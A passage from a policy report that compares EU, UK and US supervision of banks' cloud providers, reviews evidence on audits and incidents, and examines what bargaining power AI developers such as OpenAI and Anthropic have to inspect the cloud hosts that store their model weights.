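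*The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2019 that examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had visited an Amazon site in Virginia that April. They were interested in the resilience and backup systems of Amazon's cloud. Amazon was reportedly wary, and had them read some documents on its own laptops without taking anything away. If so, Amazon set conditions that a bank would be unlikely to impose on its supervisor, even though the examiners had broad legal power.

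The visit indicates that the Federal Reserve considered the Act to cover a hyperscaler and that Amazon let the examiners in. It does not show how thoroughly they examined anything below the customer's virtual machine, such as firmware or the virtualisation layer.

The Act is still the American counterpart of the newer European regimes, and British regulators named it alongside DORA in 2024 as a law with similar aims. Britain and the EU name the companies they oversee, but the US agencies do not publish their examination reports or a list of the suppliers they examine, so outsiders cannot tell whether visits to Amazon, Google and Microsoft have become routine.

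**Enforcement and cost.** The agencies can issue orders to carry out the Act. They can also seek penalties from an outside contractor under general banking law, but only in narrow circumstances, for example if it knowingly or recklessly took part in an unsafe practice that was likely to harm the bank. It is usually easier to press the bank, which needs its regulator's goodwill and can demand changes from its supplier. Suppliers pay no regular oversight fee like the EU's. The agencies pay for this oversight from their own budgets, and the OCC may charge a bank when it examines an especially risky or important supplier.

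A separate US rule, in force since 2022, requires a service provider to alert its bank customers to a serious disruption as soon as possible. A bank must tell its regulator within 36 hours of determining that an incident is serious enough to report. In the British consultation, one respondent cited this rule and DORA to argue that cloud providers should not have to report directly to regulators. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators disagreed because they wanted prompt, direct notice of incidents and expected the provider and the affected firms each to have information that the other lacked.

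### The three systems compared

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a provider comes under oversight | The ESAs designate it | The Treasury designates it | A bank uses it for a covered service |
| Who examines it | Joint teams under a Lead Overseer | The Bank of England, PRA and FCA, or an outside expert | The federal bank regulators |
| Access to premises | By the overseer's decision inside the EU, by consent outside it | By agreement, or with a warrant | As part of an examination of work done for a bank |
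| Can authorities order a repair? | No, they recommend it | Yes | Yes, though pressing the bank may be easier |
| Can they fine the provider? | Yes, for withholding information or obstructing an inspection | No | Only in narrow circumstances |
| Whom the provider must tell about an incident | Its financial customers | Its financial customers and the regulators | Its bank customers |
| What banks learn from oversight | The risks behind recommendations | The provider's redacted self-assessment | The open part of the examiners' report |
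| Who pays | The provider | Under consultation | Mainly the agencies |

On paper, US regulators have the broadest power, because they don't have to designate a provider first and can treat its work for a bank as the bank's own. UK regulators have the most direct power to act once they have found a problem, and the EU has the clearest way to punish a provider that hides a problem. A regulator with all three powers would be much better placed than any of these regulators is now.

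The American system has a practical advantage for a developer that wants to protect its model weights. Much of the hyperscalers' engineering is in the United States, so federal examiners can visit sites in places such as Virginia without a foreign government's permission. If banks rely on the software that separates one customer from another, examiners could inspect it and order or negotiate a repair that would protect every customer on the same machines. The developer would benefit from the repair without learning about the weakness, and it would have no right to the examination report because it is not a bank.

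## What have these powers achieved so far?

Auditors and supervisors keep most of what they find at cloud providers confidential, so outsiders have to judge the banking rules by indirect evidence. An audit right makes a system safer only if a bank gets the right into its contract and uses it, the auditors find something that matters, and the provider fixes it. There are reasonable figures on the contracts and patchy ones on the audits, but almost nothing public on what providers have fixed as a result.

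### How many contracts comply, and how many audits happen?

The best figures come from the ECB, which has collected the outsourcing registers of the euro area's largest banks every year since 2022. The ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024) covers 109 banks and 59,007 contracts as of the end of 2022, of which 29,022 supported critical functions. The banks judged that 3,507 of the critical contracts (12%) did not comply with the EBA's outsourcing guidelines. About 60% of the non-compliant contracts had gone three years without an audit, and about 20% without a risk assessment. The ECB wrote in its newsletter that banks' management of outsourcing risk "must improve".

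The ECB gave audit figures only for non-compliant contracts, so the 60% it counted as unaudited is a share of those contracts, not of all critical services. These 2,123 contracts make up 7% of all critical contracts. The share would rise to 95% if banks had also audited none of the compliant contracts, which is very unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out.

The figures also cover much more than cloud computing. Only 10,427 of the critical contracts were with outside suppliers, and cloud contracts made up about 16% of all outsourcing. The register also does not record why a contract fell short, so a non-compliant contract may have had no audit clause, or an excellent one but no exit plan. The ECB warned that the true number of non-compliant contracts could be higher because banks assessed themselves.

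A year later, the non-compliant share of critical contracts had fallen by about two percentage points, to 9.9% by the end of 2023, according to the ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025). But more of the contracts that still did not comply had gone over three years without an audit. Banks may have found it easier to rewrite contracts than to send auditors. Or they may have fixed the contracts they were already looking after and left the neglected ones for later, which would raise the share of remaining contracts without a recent audit even if no bank had cut back on audits.

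Both sets of figures predate DORA. Fourteen months after the law took effect, Tuominen (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* that some banks were "lagging behind" on its requirements, particularly in renegotiating contracts with suppliers and planning for disruptions. The ECB is checking on banks through a campaign of on-site inspections.

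Banks have meanwhile become more dependent on the companies they are supposed to check. Tuominen puts cloud services at 17% of banks' technology budgets in 2025, up from about 4% in 2021. From banks' own register entries for the end of 2023, the ECB found that about 82% of the critical functions they had outsourced to outside companies were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, and 95% of those were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. For most of these functions, a bank could not easily leave its supplier after a bad audit.

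### Do providers disclose more than they used to?

The US Treasury documented the starting point in *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services* (February 2023). Banks told the Treasury that cloud providers did not give them enough information to understand the risks they were taking on, including about outages and other incidents. Smaller banks had little room to negotiate contracts, and too few people had cloud expertise.

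The Treasury then set up a steering group of regulators and industry executives. In July 2024 the Treasury and the financial industry published voluntary guides, which included advice on contract terms and on what providers should disclose. The binding changes since 2023 have come from Europe, where DORA now sets contract terms and Britain requires designated providers to write self-assessments for their customers.

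The providers' financial-services addenda suggest that European law changed contracts, and so does the timing. A speaker from a major cloud provider told the Eurofi seminar in March 2026 that the company had begun rolling out DORA contract terms in 2024, shortly before the law applied.

There is much less evidence about repairs. The speaker also said that extensive audits had supported the company's security before DORA, but gave no example of a weakness an auditor had found. Public examples are hard to find, and the closest thing to one is still the complaint from Deutsche Börse's cloud lead about having to chase providers for fixes.

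### What 3,383 incidents can and cannot show

DORA requires financial firms to report every major technology incident to their supervisors. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) is the first summary of these reports. It counts 3,383 incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm.

Failures at third parties caused 29% of the incidents, or about 980. These third parties include other financial firms and infrastructure providers as well as technology companies, so this is not a count of cloud failures. About 10% of all incidents involved cybersecurity.

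The ESAs suggest that the low share of cyber incidents may mean existing safeguards work. They may be right, but these figures are poor evidence about safeguards in general and even worse evidence about audits.

There is no earlier year to compare with. Banks and payment firms had reported major incidents under a payments law since 2018, but most other financial firms had not. Next year's comparison will also be difficult, because firms are still learning to fill in the forms, and some gave dates where the form asked for sums of money. The ESAs also left out about 15% of the incidents firms notified, because the final reports had not arrived by February 2026.

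One failure can also be counted many times, because small banks in the same group often share a supplier and each affected bank has to report. Suppose a supplier to 60 small banks has one outage in the first year, and a supplier to a single large bank has ten in the second. The number of reports falls from 60 to ten, even though there were ten times as many outages.

Better auditing could even increase the number of reported incidents, because a bank that has made its provider improve its monitoring will detect and report incidents that it used to miss.

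Most importantly, the published figures don't connect incidents to audits. To learn whether audits work, somebody would need to know which services auditors had examined before they failed, what the auditors had found, and whether the provider had acted on it. A supervisor could then compare similar services with and without a recent audit. (Even this would be tricky, since banks are supposed to audit the riskiest services most often, which could make audits look as if they caused failures.)

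The European Supervisory Authorities plan to link incident reports with the registers of banks' technology contracts, which should help them identify incidents that start at critical providers. Adding the date and scope of the last audit would make the data far more useful for judging whether the rules work.

### Could an audit have prevented the October 2025 outage?

On the night of 19 October 2025, Pacific time, part of Amazon's cloud, AWS, failed in northern Virginia. According to AWS, the fault was in software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. One of several copies of the program that updates these addresses fell behind and overwrote a new set with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted the set that was in use. The database's address in that region stopped working, and the software could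 not repair the damage itself.

Engineers restored the database in about three hours, but by then the failure had spread. The system that starts new virtual machines had built up a backlog too large for it to work through, and full recovery took until the following afternoon. In Britain, customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts. The chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the government why it had not yet designated AWS as a critical third party. The government did so the following July.

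An auditor would probably not have found the original fault. It depended on an unusual delay in one program while another was cleaning up, and AWS's engineers, who had the code, had missed it. The European banks' pooled audit of AWS had ended ten months earlier. Its published topics included privileged users and the detection of security incidents, and an auditor could have examined both thoroughly without looking at the address software.

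An audit would have had a better chance of finding the problem with the recovery. AWS said its engineers had no established procedure for dealing with the backlog in the system that starts virtual machines. Auditors can check for this kind of gap without understanding every line of code. They can ask which systems everything else depends on, what happens if one of them is unavailable for three hours, and when staff last practised restoring it. A bank could also have asked which of its own services would stop if AWS's Virginia region failed, including services it believed were running in Europe.

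An audit might have shortened the outage or reduced its effect on a particular bank, but it would probably not have prevented it. The ESAs attribute the year's peaks in reported incidents to events in February, April and May rather than to this outage, so its effect on EU finance may have been smaller than the headlines suggested.

Two of the events that did cause peaks did not involve a hyperscaler. In February, a storage component failed in TARGET, the central banks' own payment and settlement system, and stopped its main payment service for about ten hours. The ESAs describe the malfunction as unprecedented in similar systems worldwide. As with the AWS fault, auditors had a better chance of speeding up the switch to the backup site than of predicting the failure.

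In April a blackout cut power across Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. The data centres of major banks and insurers kept running on backup generators, although many customers could not reach them because the telecoms networks had failed. Backup power is easy to inspect and test, so this is mild evidence that such checks are worthwhile, but banks had good reasons to own generators long before DORA.

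### The ECB's 2026 findings

Large banks are meant to check their cloud providers. The ECB in turn reviews each of these banks every year and scores its risks. In the 2026 review, it found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026).

trend.at's *EZB* (2026) reports that in the same review the ECB imposed new corrective measures on 78 banks, and that the number of new measures fell by about half from the year before. Only 12% of them concerned operational risk, which includes technology failures, compared with 33% for credit risk. The ECB also said it was giving higher priority to material weaknesses, so the number may have fallen because it now orders fewer fixes for minor problems. That is a more likely explanation for a drop of half in one year than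 a sudden improvement in the banks.

These two results matter here because a bank that struggles with its own technology may also struggle to audit a hyperscaler's. They don't measure cloud security, since a bank with an excellent cloud provider can still score badly if its own staff run old systems carelessly.

The ECB published its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) on 19 November, the same day as the review's results. The priorities focus on banks' financial and operational resilience (ECB, 2026). Operational resilience and technology were already the second priority in the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025), and after the previous annual review the ECB (2025) told banks to do more to fix their cyber defences and their arrangements with suppliers.

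The threat has also grown, so persistent weaknesses need not mean that supervision has failed. In July 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, warned that frontier AI models can find and exploit software flaws faster than financial firms can respond. It had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" within a few months, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The ECB asked the heads of large banks for action plans by the autumn. The incident figures for 2025 are a poor guide to how well the same defences would work against these newer attacks.

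### Supervisors' claims and the industry's complaints

Supervisors say they are making progress, much of it in what they know and how many experts they have. Tuominen credits DORA with helping the ECB detect disruptions and understand which suppliers banks depend on. The new reports showed that changes to technology, such as software updates, were a root cause of 38% of the major incidents banks reported in 2025. The EBA has found "notable improvements" since 2022 in how national authorities build their technology expertise, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes follow up report on ICT risk assessment under the SREP* (2026). The ESAs' annual report for 2025, as summarised by Sikder (2026) in *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*, highlights the designation of 19 providers and new tools for coordinating on cyber incidents.

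These preparations are useful, since an authority cannot oversee a provider sensibly without knowing which banks use it. But they do not make the provider's customers any safer until somebody uses them to get a weakness fixed.

Banks mostly complain about duplication. Carsten Schmitt, Commerzbank's finance chief, wrote in the same magazine as Tuominen that banks must report incidents under several overlapping laws, each with its own definitions, thresholds, forms and deadlines. Schmitt thinks this pulls staff away from dealing with the incident. He also expects the EU's proposed remedy, a single entry point for all the reports, to create more work, because banks would have to rebuild the DORA reporting systems they have just finished. Banks have an obvious interest in fewer rules, but a public representative at the Eurofi seminar agreed that firms often report the same incident several times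 in slightly different formats, without necessarily improving security.

This complaint is about incident reports, so it does not show that audits are wasteful. Judging whether they are would require figures on what a typical audit costs the banks and the provider, and neither side has published them.

Cloud providers are more polite about their overseers. Nathaly Rey of Google Cloud welcomed DORA and said it was "still early days". She wants the EU, British and American regimes to aim for the same outcomes and reuse each other's findings, so that providers do not face conflicting demands. The provider's speaker at Eurofi likewise asked supervisors to judge results rather than prescribe methods. Judging results is reasonable for outages, where anyone can measure how long a service was down, but it works badly for theft, because providers with weak controls and those with strong ones can both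 report that nobody has stolen anything.

Another industry speaker at the seminar said DORA's decisive test would come when the industry faced a major incident. An official there said the financial sector had not yet had a major cyberattack.

### Keeping services running and keeping data secret

Nearly all of this evidence is about outages. In the ESAs' figures, most incidents qualified as major because of how long a service was down or how many customers and transactions it affected. Two-thirds caused little or no disruption to customers and transactions. Supervisors can make a fair case that European finance copes well with outages, though they can't yet show how much audits have contributed.

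There is far less evidence about secrecy. Of the cyber incidents, 31% involved stealing or manipulating data, including identity theft, and 33% were floods of traffic meant to knock a website offline, which expose no secrets. If 10% of 3,383 incidents were cyber incidents, roughly 100, or 3% of all incidents, involved data theft or manipulation. The ESAs do not say how many of these began at a cloud provider, or how many involved theft alone.

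The low number is less reassuring than it looks. Customers notice an outage within minutes, so a bank is very unlikely to leave a long one unreported. But if a thief copies a file and nobody detects it, the supervisor gets no report, and the statistics are the same as if no theft had happened.

Simulated attacks would provide better evidence, because the testers know whether they got in. DORA requires certain large banks to undergo one at least every three years. Outside specialists use the methods of real attackers against the bank's live systems, and providers of important services must cooperate. Tuominen wrote in March 2026 that the first cycle had started and that the ECB had notified more than 80 banking groups. But the testers' target is the bank, and they will usually take the easiest route into it. If they can reach the payment records with a bank employee's stolen password, they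 don't need to attack the virtualisation layer, and the test will provide little evidence of whether someone else could breach it.

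## What bargaining power do AI developers have over cloud providers?

A bank can tell its cloud provider that the law requires an inspection clause, whereas a frontier AI developer has to negotiate for one. The largest developers' heavy spending on computing should give them considerable bargaining power. But they need computing capacity urgently, they have committed to pay for much of it years ahead, and several of their providers are also their shareholders or rivals.

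### Who hosts whom

Anthropic's spending commitments to cloud providers are unusually visible because it published the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. Under the amended version, Google is due a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic owes this $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the providers deliver it.

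It has also signed agreements with other suppliers in 2026:

- In May it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns xAI, which develops the Grok models.
- In July it agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of computing capacity from the chipmaker AMD, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). (The industry measures large data centres by the electricity they use.)
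- In early August it signed a six-year, $10 billion agreement with Volta, a cloud company that had only just launched, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*.
- Later that month it reportedly agreed to a six-year, $45 billion contract with the cloud company Nscale for 460 megawatts at a single campus, according to Kobie (2026), in *Reports*.

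Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ a lot. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to the company's results, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two figures probably cover different things. The SpaceX agreement, for example, is worth nearly $45 billion if it runs its full term, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic is certain to owe only about three months' fees, or $3.75 billion.

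OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to list next year. OpenAI's largest known commitments are to the big cloud companies. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, and Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with OpenAI a week later.

OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. Their three agreements of March, May and September 2025 are worth up to about $22.4 billion in total, according to CoreWeave (2025). In January 2026 OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras for 750 megawatts of computing capacity, which Cerebras will host and build in stages through 2028. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the value above $10 billion. Gardizy and Pau, in *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on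 Cerebras Chips*, reported that OpenAI had agreed to spend more than $20 billion over three years.

### Developers with their own data centres

A developer that owns its data centres can inspect them at any time. Google, Meta and xAI own much of their infrastructure. SpaceX spent $12.7 billion on AI data centres and chips in 2025 and another $7.72 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. Google planned to raise $80 billion for its expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

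Even Google and Meta, which own data centres, rent computing power from others. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in total. Meta has had a contract with CoreWeave since December 2023. Owning data centres therefore reduces a developer's need for inspection rights but does not remove it, unless the developer keeps its most valuable weights in its own data centres and uses rented machines for other work.

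A developer that owns few data centres would also need years to reduce its reliance on cloud providers by building its own, because each one has to be planned, powered and filled with chips. The developer would then have to hire the guards and engineers whose work it would otherwise have inspected. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which is enough to start building, but it needs more computing power before any new data centre could open.

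### What two published contracts contain

Cloud contracts for frontier AI are normally secret, but CoreWeave, a public company, has filed two of its master agreements with the US securities regulator. These contain the general terms for individual orders. One is its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, from May 2025, and the other is its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from December 2023.

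Neither published text contains an audit clause or gives the customer any right to enter a data centre, interview staff or read the provider's access logs. OpenAI and Meta may still have such rights in the unpublished parts of their contracts. CoreWeave left out the security standards annexed to each contract and blacked out many passages in the main text. The order forms are also missing, and OpenAI's override everything else in its contract.

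OpenAI and CoreWeave signed a separate master agreement on 7 March 2025, according to a loan document reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. The OpenAI contract from May treats information that one side obtains "through inspection or observation" as confidential. This suggests that the lawyers expected some visits, but the confidentiality clause does not give either side a right to make them.

**Testing.** OpenAI may "probe, scan, penetrate, or test the vulnerability" of CoreWeave's systems, which include the hardware and infrastructure of CoreWeave's subcontractors. Many banks would like to have this right, which lets OpenAI hire people to try to break in. OpenAI must take reasonable care not to cause a security incident, and it can't complain about any outage that its test causes.

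OpenAI must also give CoreWeave the test results promptly, and most of them become CoreWeave's confidential information. If OpenAI found a way into the machines, it could not freely warn another developer that used them. A separate clause bars OpenAI from reverse-engineering CoreWeave's systems to derive their source code. That could hinder a firmware check, because the tester often has to take the firmware apart to find out what it does.

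The security standards clause requires CoreWeave to protect OpenAI's data at least as rigorously as its own and other customers' data, and to at least match recognised industry standards such as SOC 2 and ISO. CoreWeave must also provide information about the standards it uses, on reasonable request. It could argue that its existing reports satisfy this requirement, since the clause does not mention evidence of how well the controls work.

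Under OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, a request for stricter security is handled like a request for any other new feature. CoreWeave must provide it unless doing so is technologically or commercially impracticable, and OpenAI pays the cost plus a margin. The two sides still have to agree on an order form. If CoreWeave declines and OpenAI disagrees, they must meet within ten days to look for an alternative.

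**Incidents.** CoreWeave must tell OpenAI in writing about a security incident "without undue delay", preserve the evidence and cooperate with the investigation. CoreWeave redacted its deadline for giving notice, but OpenAI's deadline for telling CoreWeave about incidents is public, at 72 hours. An intruder entering a subcontractor's facility that holds OpenAI's confidential information counts as an incident, even if nobody knows whether the intruder took anything.

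The contract's ordinary cap on damages does not apply to breaches of confidentiality, but a separate cap covers CoreWeave's breaches of its security standards. CoreWeave redacted the amounts of both caps. Stolen weights could fall under either rule, so the two sides would likely dispute which one applies. Either side could terminate for a material breach that the other fails to fix in time, but CoreWeave redacted the number of days allowed. After termination, CoreWeave would have to keep the service running for a transition period, whose length is also unpublished.

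The table compares the public terms with those that DORA requires when a cloud service supports a critical or important function of a bank.

| Subject | OpenAI and CoreWeave | Meta and CoreWeave | A bank's contract under DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting premises | No clause in the public text | No clause in the public text | Required |
| Testing the provider's systems | OpenAI may test, and must share the results | No clause in the public text | Provider must cooperate in simulated attacks |
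| Information about security | On reasonable request | On reasonable request; if refused, Meta may cut off CoreWeave's access to its data | Whatever an audit of the service needs |
| Stricter security | CoreWeave must supply it unless impracticable, at cost plus a margin | CoreWeave may choose to supply it for a fee | Measures must suit the bank's regulatory duties |
| Incident notice | Without undue delay; deadline redacted | Immediately; latest deadline redacted | Notice of anything that might materially affect the service |
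| Grounds for leaving over security | Unrepaired material breach | Unrepaired material breach | Also "evidenced weaknesses" in managing technology risk |
| Inspection by a public authority | No clause in the public text | No clause in the public text | Required |

OpenAI got better testing terms and stricter security requirements than Meta, while Meta got stronger wording on incident notice and on what happens if CoreWeave withholds information. OpenAI also tightly limited CoreWeave's power to suspend its service, whereas CoreWeave may suspend Meta's at its own discretion for emergency maintenance or security. Meta was by far the richer company, so wealth alone does not explain OpenAI's better terms. CoreWeave may have wanted OpenAI's business more, or OpenAI may have bargained harder because it depended more on rented machines, but two contracts signed 17 months apart are too few to tell.

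### Could OpenAI find the forty engineers?

In the earlier example, a bank's auditor found that forty of a provider's engineers had permanent access to machines that most of them rarely needed to use. Suppose the same were true of the CoreWeave machines that hold OpenAI's weights.

OpenAI could ask which standards CoreWeave follows for staff access, and CoreWeave might answer with its SOC 2 report. Nothing in the public text would let OpenAI demand the list of engineers. OpenAI could instead send testers to attack the management system. They might steal one engineer's password and reach the machines, which would demonstrate a serious weakness. But this kind of test is poor at showing how many people have access, and the testers would learn little about the other 39 engineers, whose access CoreWeave's systems treat as legitimate.

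If OpenAI learned about all forty, it could argue that CoreWeave had failed to maintain "appropriate" safeguards. CoreWeave could reply that it met the agreed standards and that temporary approvals would be a new feature. OpenAI would probably just pay for the feature, since a better approval system costs very little next to a contract worth billions, but it would first have to discover the problem, which is the difficult part.

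CoreWeave rents OpenAI "bare metal", meaning whole physical machines, so OpenAI doesn't depend on CoreWeave's virtualisation software to keep other customers away from its data and should worry less about this than an ordinary cloud customer would. It still relies on CoreWeave for the buildings, maintenance staff, management systems and much of the firmware.

### What developers publicly ask of their hosts

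In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI called for six security measures for the machines that run advanced models. They include chips that can prove their identity before they receive the key to encrypted weights, stronger separation between customers, tighter physical security at data centres, and audit programmes specific to AI. It wanted these audits because existing standards such as SOC 2 do not cover everything an AI developer needs to know. This is a fairly direct request for better assurance from hosts, but OpenAI addressed it to the whole industry, and no provider has to comply.

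Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The October 2024 version required Anthropic itself to document how any model that needed its stronger security standard would meet that standard's criteria, even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic would need evidence from the partner to do this honestly, so the policy gave its negotiators a reason to ask for it.

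A cloud provider has less reason to take a company's policy seriously than a law such as DORA, which a bank's negotiators cannot change if the provider objects. A company can change its own policy, and Anthropic has done so several times since 2024.

### What gives a large developer leverage

An AI developer's most obvious bargaining advantage is the size of its payments. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year, and losing that money would hurt SpaceX badly. The payments are more than SpaceX spent on AI data centres and chips in all of 2025, and would cover about half of that spending at the faster pace of early 2026.

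Such payments also make the direct cost of an inspection almost irrelevant. If a thorough yearly inspection of SpaceX's sites cost $15 million, including SpaceX's staff time, Anthropic could pay for all of it by adding 0.1% to its bill. If a provider refuses an inspection on that scale, its reason is probably secrecy or inconvenience.

Using several providers also gives a developer bargaining power. Anthropic has at least six hosts, so it can ask each for terms that another has granted and send new work to the more cooperative ones. A young company like Volta has an especially strong reason to agree, because a $10 billion customer establishes its reputation. An inspection would also be most useful there, because a company that has only just launched has no track record for a SOC 2 type 2 report to cover.

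Spreading work among more hosts improves a developer's bargaining position, but each additional host that holds a copy of the same weights is another place they can be stolen from. If five of the six hosts let Anthropic inspect them thoroughly and one refuses, a thief can concentrate on the one that refused. A developer can limit the damage by sending only older or weaker models to hosts it can't inspect.

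The largest developers also help design the machines and finance the buildings. Gardizy and Pau reported that OpenAI agreed to give Cerebras around $1 billion towards data centres. The CoreWeave contract refers to parts of CoreWeave's systems that follow OpenAI's specifications, and it bars CoreWeave from changing an agreed technical specification without OpenAI's written consent.

Being involved before a data centre is built may be worth more to an AI developer than an audit right, because the developer can specify locked cages around its servers, tamper sensors and a separate management network. It then needs to check only that the provider built and maintained what it ordered, which is easier than persuading the provider to rebuild a finished data centre. Even with a good design, the developer needs to repeat its checks because staff access changes from week to week.

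Some developers have acquired a financial interest in their suppliers. AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025) entitles OpenAI to buy shares in AMD on certain conditions. OpenAI is also due to receive warrants for a minority of Cerebras's shares, and its stake could grow as it spends more. A minority shareholder normally has no right to enter a company's data centres, but a supplier that gives shares to win a customer would probably also agree to an inspection clause if the customer made it a priority.

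The last source of leverage is the threat to leave. The 90 days' notice in the SpaceX agreement makes this threat far more credible than it is for most banks. Google negotiated a right to terminate its own agreement if SpaceX failed to provide the promised Nvidia chips by 30 September 2026. Lawyers could easily draft a similar right to leave if the provider refused an inspection or failed to fix a serious problem that an inspection found. Google's clause suggests that large customers get firm exit rights for the things they care about most, which in this case was prompt delivery.

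### What takes the leverage away

AI developers are short of computing capacity. Even Google, which has its own data centres and chips, has gone to SpaceX for more. Anthropic "scrambled" to line up agreements because demand for its products took it by surprise, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. A company in this position may not want to delay a deal by negotiating over access logs while its customers hit their usage limits. The provider knows this and may have other buyers waiting.

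When chips are scarce, a mutual exit right also favors the provider. SpaceX, like Anthropic, can give 90 days' notice, and then rent the machines to somebody else or use them for Grok. Anthropic would have three months to replace a very large number of chips, which is much harder than copying the weights to another provider.

Long commitments also weaken a developer's bargaining position. Anthropic must pay the three hyperscalers the $276.2 billion it has committed even if it moves its models elsewhere, so carrying out a threat to leave would hurt Anthropic first. Its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A developer in this position has little room for a dispute that interrupts its service, because it could lose customers and still owe the same bills.

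The best time to ask for an inspection right is therefore before signing. A developer that missed that chance will get others if it keeps growing, because each new order is a new negotiation. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has already ordered.

### Providers as shareholders

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own part of Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), and Microsoft is also a major shareholder in OpenAI. A developer may hesitate to accuse a cloud provider of poor security when it also wants that provider's next investment. Google, for instance, can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

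This influence has limits. Rijo reports that Amazon's stake may not exceed 12%, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep control through a special class of shares. With $131 billion on hand, Anthropic also depends less on any one investor than it used to.

A cloud provider that owns shares in a developer also has a good reason to protect the developer's model weights. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune reported in June, a 12% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $116 billion, and a theft that let competitors run its best model for free could destroy much of that value. Investment therefore probably makes the provider more careful and the developer less willing to press it, but it does not help the developer check whether the provider has been careful enough.

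### Providers as rivals

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop AI models or own a company that does. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at a site called Colossus II and that Anthropic's agreements covered capacity at Colossus and Colossus II (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic may therefore be running its models at the site where a competitor trains its own.

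This gives Anthropic another reason to inspect, since some of SpaceX's employees work for a company that would benefit from Anthropic's secrets. It also gives SpaceX a better reason to refuse. An Anthropic engineer who toured Colossus II might learn how many chips xAI uses, how it connects them and how often they break. Bank auditors don't pose this threat to Amazon, because banks don't sell cloud computing.

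An outside auditor could solve much of this by examining the controls and reporting only what concerns the customer. Google's standard privacy terms already let it object to an auditor that is a competitor, so it would presumably insist on an outside firm if Anthropic asked to inspect its data centres.

Under its contract with CoreWeave, Meta could terminate the agreement if a direct competitor of Meta took over CoreWeave. The same clause would be of little use to Anthropic in a contract with Google, which was already a competitor when the two companies first did business.

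### A large developer, a small developer and a bank

Suppose a small AI developer and a small savings bank each spend $2 million a year with the same hyperscaler. The developer has trained a specialised model that would help someone design dangerous viruses, and the bank runs its payments on the cloud.

A bank can get the right to inspect a cloud provider by asking for the provider's financial-services addendum, which is already written for all regulated customers. A small AI developer gets the standard agreement and the reports that every customer can download, because the provider would lose more by hosting an inspection than by losing the account. The developer's bargaining power does not depend on how much harm a thief could do with its model.

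A large developer is in a much better position than the small one, and in some respects better than the savings bank. It can influence the design of the data centre, pay for stricter security and, in OpenAI's case, test the provider's systems by attacking them, whereas a bank has to take the provider's product largely as it is. But the savings bank has a documented right to inspect premises, and the public evidence does not establish that OpenAI has the same right at CoreWeave.

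Banks also benefit from each other's bargaining, because they all need similar clauses and the requirements are public. AI developers negotiate separately and keep the results secret. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave makes even the contract's existence confidential, and CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to file it. If one developer won a strong inspection right, other developers might never learn of it.

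A bank's main advantage over an AI developer in negotiating with a cloud provider is that the law forbids the bank to trade away its audit and access rights. A provider might offer a developer 50,000 chips two months sooner if the developer drops its request for inspections, and a developer that is losing customers for lack of chips would be tempted to accept.

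## Could a bank-style audit show that model weights are safe?

A developer that gives up an inspection right to get chips sooner loses out only if the inspection would have found something. A bank-style audit could find many problems, such as engineers with access they don't need, badly stored encryption keys and alarms that nobody answers. If the host fixed them, the developer's weights would be much harder to steal. But the audit could not show that nobody had already copied the weights, and it would be least reliable at detecting theft by foreign intelligence services, which are best at hiding the evidence.

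### A theft that nobody can undo

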